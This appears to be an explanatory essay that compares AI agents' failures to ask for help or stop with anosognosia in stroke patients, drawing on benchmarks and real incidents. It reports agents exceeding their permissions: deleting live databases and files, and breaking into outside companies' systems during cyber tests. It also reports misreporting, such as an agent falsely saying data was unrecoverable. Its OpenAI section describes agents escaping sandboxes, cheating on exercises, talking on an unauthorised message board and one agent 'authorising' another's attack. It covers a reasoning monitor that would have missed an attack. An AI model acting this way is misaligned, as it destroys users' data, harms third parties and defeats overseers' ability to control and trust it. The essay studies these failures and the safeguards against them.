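An agent that cannot complete a task correctly by itself can still avoid harm by asking for help or stopping. Getting help takes four steps. Suppose a user wants to know how many "quick pit stops" a racing database contains, and nothing in the database defines "quick". The agent has to notice that the definition is missing and judge that it cannot work out the meaning alone. It then has to put a precise question to someone who knows, such as "What is the longest stop that counts as quick?", and use the answer. A mistake at any step produces a wrong count that may look normal to the user.

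A patient who does not know that their leg is paralyzed sees no need for help and never presses the call button. The comparison with agents is looser here than it was for estimates of success, because most tests of whether agents ask or stop involve missing information, missing permission or an impossible task. An agent that needs a definition does not lack a skill, since even the most capable model would need that definition. Agents that hand questions to a stronger model, like the one Shaikh simulated, are an exception.

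### Tasks with hidden gaps

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) adapts 300 tasks from existing tests. Half involve changing real software projects, and half involve writing a query that retrieves an answer from a database. Specialists hid three to five obstacles in each task. They removed a necessary detail (42% of the obstacles), made a request ambiguous (36%) or added conflicting instructions (22%). They did not hide details that an experienced programmer could guess, such as a standard number of retries.

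The agents could ask questions of a simulated human. A language model compared each question with the list of obstacles and supplied the missing detail if the question was about one of them. Otherwise it replied only that the question was irrelevant. To ensure that failures would mostly come from poor decisions about asking rather than a lack of skill, the researchers kept tasks that models almost never solved without asking, but that at least one model nearly always solved when given every detail from the start.

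Agents discover most obstacles only after they start working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the obstacles in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the task descriptions. Asking questions only at the start would therefore not be enough.

Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions in two ways. Recall is the share of obstacles the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern an obstacle. Ask-F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. In their example, an agent asks fifty questions about a task with five obstacles and uncovers four of them. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

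The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, along with the quality of its questions.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% | 1.7 |
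| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 4.7 |

The success rates and scores come from the paper's main results table. The longer leaderboard gives slightly different figures, such as 39% and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 38% and 12%, and a summary chart combines both kinds of task into totals between 4% and 24%.

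The success rates make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent has to resolve every obstacle to solve a task. Suppose an agent has an independent 62% chance of asking about each of four obstacles. It would ask about all four in only 15% of attempts, and would have a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That happens to be the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks, where its recall was 62%. A colleague who asked about three out of five gaps would seem fairly conscientious, but would still usually deliver the wrong result.

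The simulated human was also less helpful than a real colleague. It rejected questions that were too broad, and if a question covered two obstacles, it addressed only one of them. A person would probably have asked what the agent meant.

### Where asking breaks down

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found a different pattern in each family of models. The GPT models usually did not detect the gap. They asked fewer than two questions per task, although the tasks had almost four obstacles on average. In one case, GPT-5.4's reference material stated that a database column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but the agent used it anyway to measure "stable economic conditions".

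Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong but did not act on it. The researchers report that Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted its work anyway in nine (45%) of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. There were only 20 such failures, and Claude had nobody to ask in those runs. When it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20, so the option made little difference.

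Gemini 3.1 Pro detected many of the gaps in the database tasks, but it asked an average of 6.6 questions per task, and more than half were irrelevant. On software tasks, it asked far fewer questions and behaved more like the GPT models.

Elfeki and colleagues regard these patterns as stable properties of the models. Their results suggest that the patterns also depend on the task, since Claude's precision was 62% on database tasks but 28% on software tasks.

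An agent's instructions and the software around it also have a large effect on whether it asks for help. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents that have built-in tools for asking the user questions on the same kind of task. With standard settings, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) solved 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) solved 3%. The agents rarely used these tools, partly because some of the software discourages questions once an agent moves from planning to writing code.

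The researchers then added detailed instructions about asking questions and a second tool for asking them. Codex's success rate rose to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only to 15%. The most effective instruction for Codex was that it had to ask or it would fail the task, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. The same instruction led Claude Code to ask less than one extra question on average. Claude Code improved more when the researchers also forbade it to infer answers from the existing code.

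Codex could not have improved as much as it did if it were incapable of noticing gaps. Either the instruction made it look for gaps it would otherwise have overlooked, or it had already been noticing them and guessing. Its default behavior may be closer to that of a stroke patient who mentions a weak arm only when asked than to anosognosia.

### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received up to one more point, in proportion to the share of obstacles it had asked about.

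This scoring gives little weight to the user's time. In a task with four obstacles, a question that uncovers a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a wasted question loses 0.1. By the threshold formula, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of uncovering an obstacle is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A busy user might prefer an agent that asks only when it is much surer the question matters.

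In a shorter account, *HiL-Bench* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues report that training raised the model's Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, so it must have used at least some of the answers. Versions trained on only one kind of task improved on the other too. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect gaps it could not close. The evidence is limited because they tested each version on only 30 new tasks of each kind. The same simulated human also judged the questions during training and testing, so the model may have partly learned which phrasings that judge accepts.

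Models released since then do much better on these tasks. By early December 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed scores of 80% for Meta's Muse Wonder, 77% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 4% for GPT-5.3 Codex. A task can't be solved without resolving all its obstacles, so in most tasks the best models must now be asking about every obstacle in at least one of their three attempts.

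Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may also have trained their models on these or similar ones. If so, the scores would exaggerate how much better the models have become at asking for help in ordinary work. Progress has also been uneven, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, below the 40% of the earlier GPT-5.5.

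### Asking for permission

An agent may know everything it needs and still have to ask, because the user has not authorized the action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a file to the trash, since the user can restore it, but the same instruction does not necessarily authorize deleting the file permanently.

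Pochampally gave ten models descriptions of 156 situations of this kind, each with a proposed action. The models could choose to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In a second experiment, the models had to carry out 48 of the situations as tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user.

Every model asked for help less often when it had to do the task than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40% to 6.7%. Similarly, some stroke patients admit that they are paralyzed and then try to walk, so interviewing them can also be misleading.

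The two experiments differed in more than one way. Models judging an action were given "ask for permission" among four options, which may have prompted that answer. Models doing the task were given neither the proposed action nor any mention of permission, so Pochampally cannot say which difference caused the drop. Even so, a company that tested its agent only by asking what it would do could badly overestimate how often it will check with users.

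Three of the models also received written rules about which actions required approval, and applied them with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. Like Codex, they could follow instructions but often did not come up with the rules themselves.

Whether a model should have asked is not always clear. Three computer science students labeled the same 156 situations, and all three agreed on only 79. People disagree about how much freedom to give an assistant, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are differences in preference.

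The experiment also tested whether agents used the answers to their questions. When an agent ended with a question, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after a simple request for permission, but only a third of the time after a question about timing, because "yes" did not make clear whether to act now or tomorrow.

### Recognizing an impossible task and stopping

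Sometimes a task is impossible even with help, and the agent should stop. Chen and colleagues' agent, for example, had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They divide the ability to handle such tasks into three parts: knowing (recognizing whether the task is possible), acting (responding appropriately) and holding (keeping a sound judgment when someone questions it, but correcting an unsound one).

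The researchers altered tasks from two collections so that nobody could properly complete them. One collection has tasks done by typing commands, and the other simulates customer service for a shop. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, earned full credit on a blocked task only if it identified the real obstacle, avoided inventing a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the correct reason.

In the baseline test on command-line tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of blocked tasks but earned full credit in 40.6%, a difference of 28 tasks. An agent would also lose credit if it explained the problem but did not formally abandon the task, so this difference is not a count of harmful actions.

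A fifth condition required the agent itself to write the notice abandoning the task. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which the surrounding software wrote the notice whenever it detected an obstacle. Without this condition, that version would have scored 83%, even though the agent wrote none of the notices.

The researchers then tried to improve the agent without retraining the model. An automated search repeatedly changed the software around the model, including the instructions and the rules for stopping, and kept the version that scored best. One search rewarded only correct stopping on blocked tasks, while a second also rewarded solving tasks that were possible.

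| Tasks | What the search rewarded | Correct response to blocked tasks | Possible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Stopping only | 45.3% → 93.8% | Not measured |
| Command line | Stopping and solving | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Shop | Stopping only | 42.2% → 60.9% | Not measured |
| Shop | Stopping and solving | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

These improvements were measured on the tasks used to choose the software, so they may partly reflect solutions that fit only those tasks. On 32 new blocked tasks in the shop, the software chosen for stopping alone was no better than the original at recognizing when to stop (both scored 25%), and it solved only 28.1% of new possible tasks, down from 59.4%. The software chosen for both aims did not do worse on possible tasks, but it responded correctly to only two more of the 32 blocked tasks than the original, which could easily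 be chance. Chen and colleagues did not test the command-line versions on new blocked tasks.

Agents had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only during the work. For example, a customer's request might look routine until the agent opened the order and found that it belonged to someone else. Even under a more lenient score that ignored why the agent stopped, the shop software chosen for both aims stopped correctly in 24% of these tasks, compared with 67% to 68% when the obstacle was visible earlier. On new tasks of this kind, every version scored zero out of 11. In patients, this would be a failure of emergent awareness, which matters most once a patient has stood up.

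To test holding, the researchers asked the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In the shop tasks, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. The question led it to give up on 3.5% of the possible tasks it had judged correctly. In the command-line tasks, no run that had failed to stop earned full credit after the question. Asking "Are you sure?" once takes little effort, but a user who kept pressing might get different results.

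### Seeing a problem but not reporting it

An agent that recognizes an obstacle and carries on does not fit the definition of anosognosia. Neurologists use the term anosodiaphoria for patients who know about a deficit but are unconcerned by it. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) applies this term to language models that apparently saw a defect in a document and approved the document anyway.

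Fukui, a psychiatrist, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, each between two distant sections that made sense on their own. In one contract, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Ten models reviewed the documents, first with one agent reading everything and then with five agents each reading a part.

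Nine of the ten models found 62% to 79% of the contradictions when one agent read the whole document, but only 0% to 26% when five agents shared it. The tenth found almost none either way. The instructions for dividing up the sections did not match the documents correctly, but when Fukui fixed this and repeated the test with one model on two documents, detection still fell from 87.5% to 15%. An agent that has seen only one of two conflicting clauses cannot notice the conflict, so this loss is not a failure of awareness.

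The comparison with anosodiaphoria comes from reading individual runs. In one review of the contract, agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in private notes that clauses that looked mutual all favored the same party. The final report flagged none of the four contradictions, but it praised the quality of the work and raised concerns about whether the group had been fair to an absent colleague. Fukui argues that the model had perceived the defect but attached no importance to it.

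The notes do not quite establish this. A reviewer could easily notice that a contract is one-sided but miss that two of its clauses cannot both apply. The defect was also in the contract, while anosodiaphoria concerns one's own deficit. Fukui describes the term as an analogy for the behavior and does not claim that the models have feelings or that the cause is the same.

Nobody knows how common the behavior is. Fukui tried to count cases with an automated judge, but only 17% to 50% of those it flagged were genuine, depending on the judge's instructions. Searching for reassuring phrases also failed, because agents can use words such as "resolved" legitimately.

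The distinction is still useful, and the blocked tasks provide better evidence for it. In the 28 where Chen and colleagues' agent identified the obstacle but did not respond correctly, better recognition would not have helped. Similarly, if a patient already knows about their paralysis but is unconcerned, a nurse will probably not prevent a fall by explaining it again.

### The cost of a question

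Agents could avoid most silent guesses by asking about everything, but the user would then have little reason to use them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes this trade-off mathematically for a person who supervises several agents at once. An agent that lacks a piece of information can keep searching for it or join the queue of agents waiting for the person. In this model, whether an agent with no other work should search or ask depends on how many of its searches have failed. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it loses less by waiting, but if every agent does this, the person receives more questions.

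A few well-chosen questions may be enough to improve an agent's results. In *JarvisBench*, Chen and Chen (2026) had a second model watch an agent, pause it when a decision depended on the user's wishes, and ask a simulated user one question. Across six agents and 20 tasks, average scores rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100, with fewer than one question per task. In the comparison runs, the user was unavailable after the first request. The watched agents therefore had the added advantage of being able to get an answer, so the results do not show that a watcher is better at asking than the agent would be.

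### Questions in everyday use

Experiments cannot show how often agents ask for help in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

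One would expect this from an agent with some sense of when it is uncertain, but complex tasks also contain more decisions for the user to make. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The company was also studying its own product and used Claude to classify the sessions.

Users' interruptions give a rough idea of what the agent fails to ask about. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. The agent could have prevented some of these by asking first. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, although the experienced users were also twice as likely to let the agent work without approving each action. Experienced users may have been watching for mistakes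 instead of checking every step.

Anthropic lists five common reasons why Claude Code stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these reasons is doubt about the agent's ability to do the task. Such doubts could be among the remaining 8%, or an agent might express them by offering a choice of approaches. But an agent that wrongly believes it has a skill has no reason to stop and ask, so the frequency of this mistake cannot be measured from the questions agents ask.

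## Damage done by AI agents acting on false beliefs

In experiments, agents usually work on copies of files and databases, so the worst result of a mistake is a failed test. In ordinary use, they often have access to the originals. Since 2025, agents have deleted live data and broken into other companies' systems, and some of the people involved have published detailed accounts. In most of these incidents, the agent carried out its commands with little trouble but was wrong about what they would affect or whether it had permission to run them.

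### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a software development platform. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the task as making a front end for a database of business contacts. According to SaaStr, Lemkin repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, eleven times in capital letters. After some of its queries returned nothing, the agent may have concluded that the database was already empty or broken. It ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

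The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it, but he got the data back. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which described a rollback that covers database changes, but the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because nobody there had realized that the test and live versions of the app shared a single database.

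The next widely reported case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder describes it in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by using an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume.

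Accounts of what PocketOS lost conflict, partly because people wrote them at different times. Crane published his while the data was still missing. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the database the next day. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. The lasting damage was therefore more than 30 hours of disruption, although the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss".

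Other reports contain more obvious errors. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as Railway's product, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) dates the deletion to Friday, April 25, but that day was a Saturday, and the deletion happened on April 24. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that researchers use, now includes that article, although the database's own summary gives the correct date.

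Crane and Railway agree on most of the gaps that people had left in the safeguards. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could delete anything in the account. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

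In July 2026 a developer reworking a website gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database and let it run commands without approval. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes what the developer wrote about it on Reddit. The agent used a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a scratch database that it can empty and rebuild, but the agent gave it the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it was to blame. Backups and other sources still held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild the site.

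Antipov's headline attributes this to the agent confusing the live system with a test one. The agent may instead have known which database was live but not that the tool would empty it.

The largest loss of files came in September 2026. A developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten related tasks had gone well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test area in which 614 folders were links to the developer's working files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a cleanup script, written by the agent, that failed to recognize the links. The script deleted 48,218 files that it should have left alone, along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the file contents that Git, a version-tracking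 program, had stored on the same computer, so Git could still list thousands of the missing files but could not restore them.

Tom's Hardware has reported similar accidents. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for its own temporary backup and deleted it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss that resulted from work meant to prevent such losses.

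### What agents say afterward

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of what the agent believed at the time. A language model asked such a question can use the record of its actions and the unhappy user's message to write an explanation that fits both. An agent that had never considered what the deletion would affect would have acted the same way and could have given the same answer.

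The agent's apologetic reply was also partly inaccurate. It said the agent had violated every principle in its instructions, but the rule it quoted about destructive actions covered only Git commands, and the agent had deleted the volume by another route. The deletion clearly went against the purpose of the rule, but a careful account would have mentioned that the rule's wording did not cover it.

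Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for approval. The agent had also been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported deleting the database.

An agent's notes from before it acts are better evidence than what it writes afterward, because it cannot yet know the outcome. These notes can still mislead, as Anthropic found when it tried to explain why its models had attacked real companies.

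### Models that took real systems for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and assessed the models' behavior. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. They did not specify which systems it could attack.

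The models made different mistakes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach it and because the fictional target had the same name.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. When it realized that this was wrong, it stopped.
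- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. It released harmful software to the public, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely.

In July Anthropic said that the models had carried out the attacks because they believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

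In the new assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records, after editing the evidence they saw, to test whether they would act differently. This comes close to changing one belief and keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment is almost impossible with patients.

Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so its false belief that it had permission probably contributed to its actions. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. During the incident, it had also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real. Believing that it was in a simulation may have made the attack easier for Mythos 5 to justify without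 being the reason for it.

Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. Anthropic regards this as a sign of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Part of the difference could instead be due to the copies not seeing the earlier context. A model that has read that it has no internet access has some reason to doubt signs of a real network, though less as those signs accumulate.

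The research model stopped the attack, but this offers limited reassurance, because the model continued it in most cases when Anthropic reran that part of the record.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on a real network.

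An AI agent's false beliefs can also spread to its supervisor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward and looks for reckless behavior. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A doctor faces a similar problem when seeking a second opinion from a spouse who is as optimistic as the patient.

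### Going ahead despite doubts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger failure in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

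The agents were looking for answers to exercises they could not solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the main causes.

The agents' own ability mattered most in this incident, but overconfidence does not obviously explain it. An agent that expects to solve an exercise has no need to search another company's systems for the answer. Many of these agents may have cheated because they correctly judged that they would otherwise fail. Knowing one's limits prevents harm only if there is an acceptable alternative, such as giving up without losing credit.

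One agent reasoned that using someone else's credentials to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but it returned to the goal of finding a solution, and the activity continued. Chen and colleagues, who tested whether agents abandon impossible tasks, cite this as a real example of an agent recognizing a limit without acting on it. This example is less clear-cut than their experiment because many agents took part, and the one that expressed doubt may not have carried out the later steps.

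A second agent correctly wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorization, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to grant this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent mistook the message for authorization and continued.

Other agents saw the message board and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Recognizing the problem was evidently enough to keep some agents from joining in.

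A false belief about the scoring also prolonged the intrusion. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they thought the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. In many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to meet this supposed requirement.

OpenAI also ran these tests without the protections it applies to its public products, and without the monitoring it used on much of its other research. Staff had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

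### Comparison with patients

The table groups the false beliefs into those about the agent's own ability, those about the task, and those about the surroundings and the effect of an action, and it lists permission separately. It leaves out Replit's original deletion because nobody knows what that agent believed when it ran the commands.

| Incident | Apparent false belief | What it concerned | Main evidence |
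|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, after the deletion | Nobody could restore the data | The task | What the agent told Lemkin |
| PocketOS | The deletion would affect only the test copy | Effect of the action | The agent's later explanation |
| Claude Opus 5 database | The tool could safely use the live database | Effect of the action | The command it ran |
| 48,218 files | The test area held nothing but copies | Surroundings | The script it wrote |
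| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | Permission | Its reasoning, and reruns with added clues |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | Surroundings | Its reasoning and its tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated | Surroundings | Its reasoning, which the reruns cast doubt on |
| Hugging Face | Another agent could authorize the attack | Permission | Its reasoning |
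| Hugging Face | The scoring would reject a stolen answer | Surroundings | Messages between agents |

None of these beliefs is mainly about the agent's own ability. One test for that is whether an accurate estimate of its own skill would have stopped the agent. A broader test, such as whether the agent overestimated its ability to act safely, would make any accident a case of overconfidence. The PocketOS agent could have doubted that it could fix the login problem and still have thought that trying to delete a test volume was harmless. Knowing that the volume held live data would have given it an obvious reason to stop.

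The September deletion is the most debatable case, because a more skillful programmer would have written a script that checked for links. Even there, the agent had just completed ten related tasks, so a high estimate of success would have seemed reasonable. An agent that destroyed files in one task out of 20 would still complete ten in a row without destroying any 60% of the time.

Most of these agents could do what they set out to do, but were wrong about where they were or what they were allowed to touch. A patient with anosognosia makes nearly the opposite mistake, and may be wrong about being able to use a leg but right about the room and the nurses' instructions. Asking the agents how likely they were to succeed, as researchers do in studies of overconfidence, might have revealed nothing unusual.

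The agents also differed from many patients in recognizing the damage after the July and September deletions and reporting it without prompting. A patient with severe anosognosia may deny that an attempt failed. The agents' reports helped the developers respond but came too late to protect the data.

Mythos 5 behaved more like such a patient when it explained away the evidence against what it said, but the resemblance may be superficial. As far as anyone can tell, a patient who gives strange reasons why their arm isn't moving sincerely believes the arm works, whereas it is unclear from the reruns whether Mythos 5 relied on its stated belief at all.

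### What the incidents leave out

Reporters and the public notice incidents because they are dramatic. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, but people rarely post about agents that work without incident. The developer who lost 48,218 files would presumably not have written about the first ten tasks. Without a count of uneventful runs, a list of incidents cannot show how often agents do damage, or whether one company's agents are more dangerous than another's. Claude models appear in most of the deletions described here, but this could be because many programmers use them.

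Anthropic's investigation is an exception, because the company searched its own records, but the rate of incidents still depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first search covered about 141,000 runs in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The later search covered 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. In most of those records the model probably had no chance to attack anyone, so the second rate is a poor measure of how a model behaves when it does. The first rate is more relevant, but that search missed some runs with internet access, including the one in the fourth incident.

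Several accounts are also hard to check. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post about the September deletion is no longer online. The July deletion rests on one person's account. Crane wrote his account during a crisis and was considering legal action, and Abdelwahab's article promotes Railway's products. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated themselves, although both gave outside researchers access. The research groups METR and Redwood Research have published their own report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR is investigating Anthropic's.

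Known incidents are probably also a skewed sample of the kinds of mistake agents make. When an agent overestimates its programming ability, it typically produces a faulty change that a test or a colleague may reject, or that causes minor trouble for months. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy can shut down a business in seconds, and that makes the news. A list of incidents would therefore contain mostly errors about surroundings and permission, even if errors about ability were far more common and did more damage in total.

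## Safeguards that do not rely on self-assessment

A call button protects only patients who think they need help, and an agent's option to ask a question is useful only if the agent notices a gap in what it knows. Treatments that restore awareness and training that teaches agents to ask are meant to improve self-assessment. Other safeguards work even if self-assessment stays wrong. Someone else can assess the patient or agent, limit what they may do, interrupt them, or make their mistakes less harmful.

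### Outside assessment

A road test does not depend on the driver's opinion. Camilleri and Whitehead reviewed studies of driving with dementia and found that road tests and recordings of everyday driving had the highest predictive accuracy. Results for other methods, including ratings by drivers and caregivers, varied greatly. But someone has to require the test, and where drivers must report their own diagnosis, that step still depends on their self-assessment.

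In practice, relatives often provide this safeguard. In one long-term study that Camilleri and Whitehead describe, a caregiver's concern was the main reason for giving up driving in 93.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for crashes and 0.7% for losing a license. Relatives can misjudge a patient's driving, and someone who lives alone may have nobody to raise a concern.

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent of a road test is to run its code. The tests should come from someone else, because an agent that has misunderstood a request will write tests with the same misunderstanding. If it has guessed that a "quick" pit stop means one under 25 seconds, its own test will check for 25 seconds and pass.

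A reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. Anthropic's monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning. Records of what an agent did are less likely to be wrong than the agent's own account. In the Tara Research Team's experiment, for example, a short program that listed the files each agent had opened would have exposed every incomplete review.

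Developers have to assess themselves as well as their models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes matching the rigor of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal. If a developer both writes and approves such a document, the decision still rests on self-assessment, though writing the argument down makes it easier for outsiders to check.

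### Graded permission

In Yelnik and colleagues' department in Paris, doctors, nurses and therapists decide together whether each patient may walk alone, with someone watching, or only with physical help. They consider the patient's physical abilities and signs of risky behavior, such as unawareness or haste, and review the decision at least once a week.

This system does not depend on patients knowing their limits, and it lets them do more as they recover. However, Yelnik and colleagues did not test whether it reduces falls. They also believe that no test or score can predict an individual's risk, so how well the system works depends on the team's judgment.

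Driving licenses can work similarly. According to Camilleri and Whitehead, licenses for drivers with dementia last one year in the United Kingdom and 6 to 12 months in Canada. Dementia usually gets worse, so the reviews at renewal mostly serve to withdraw permission, whereas stroke patients usually gain it.

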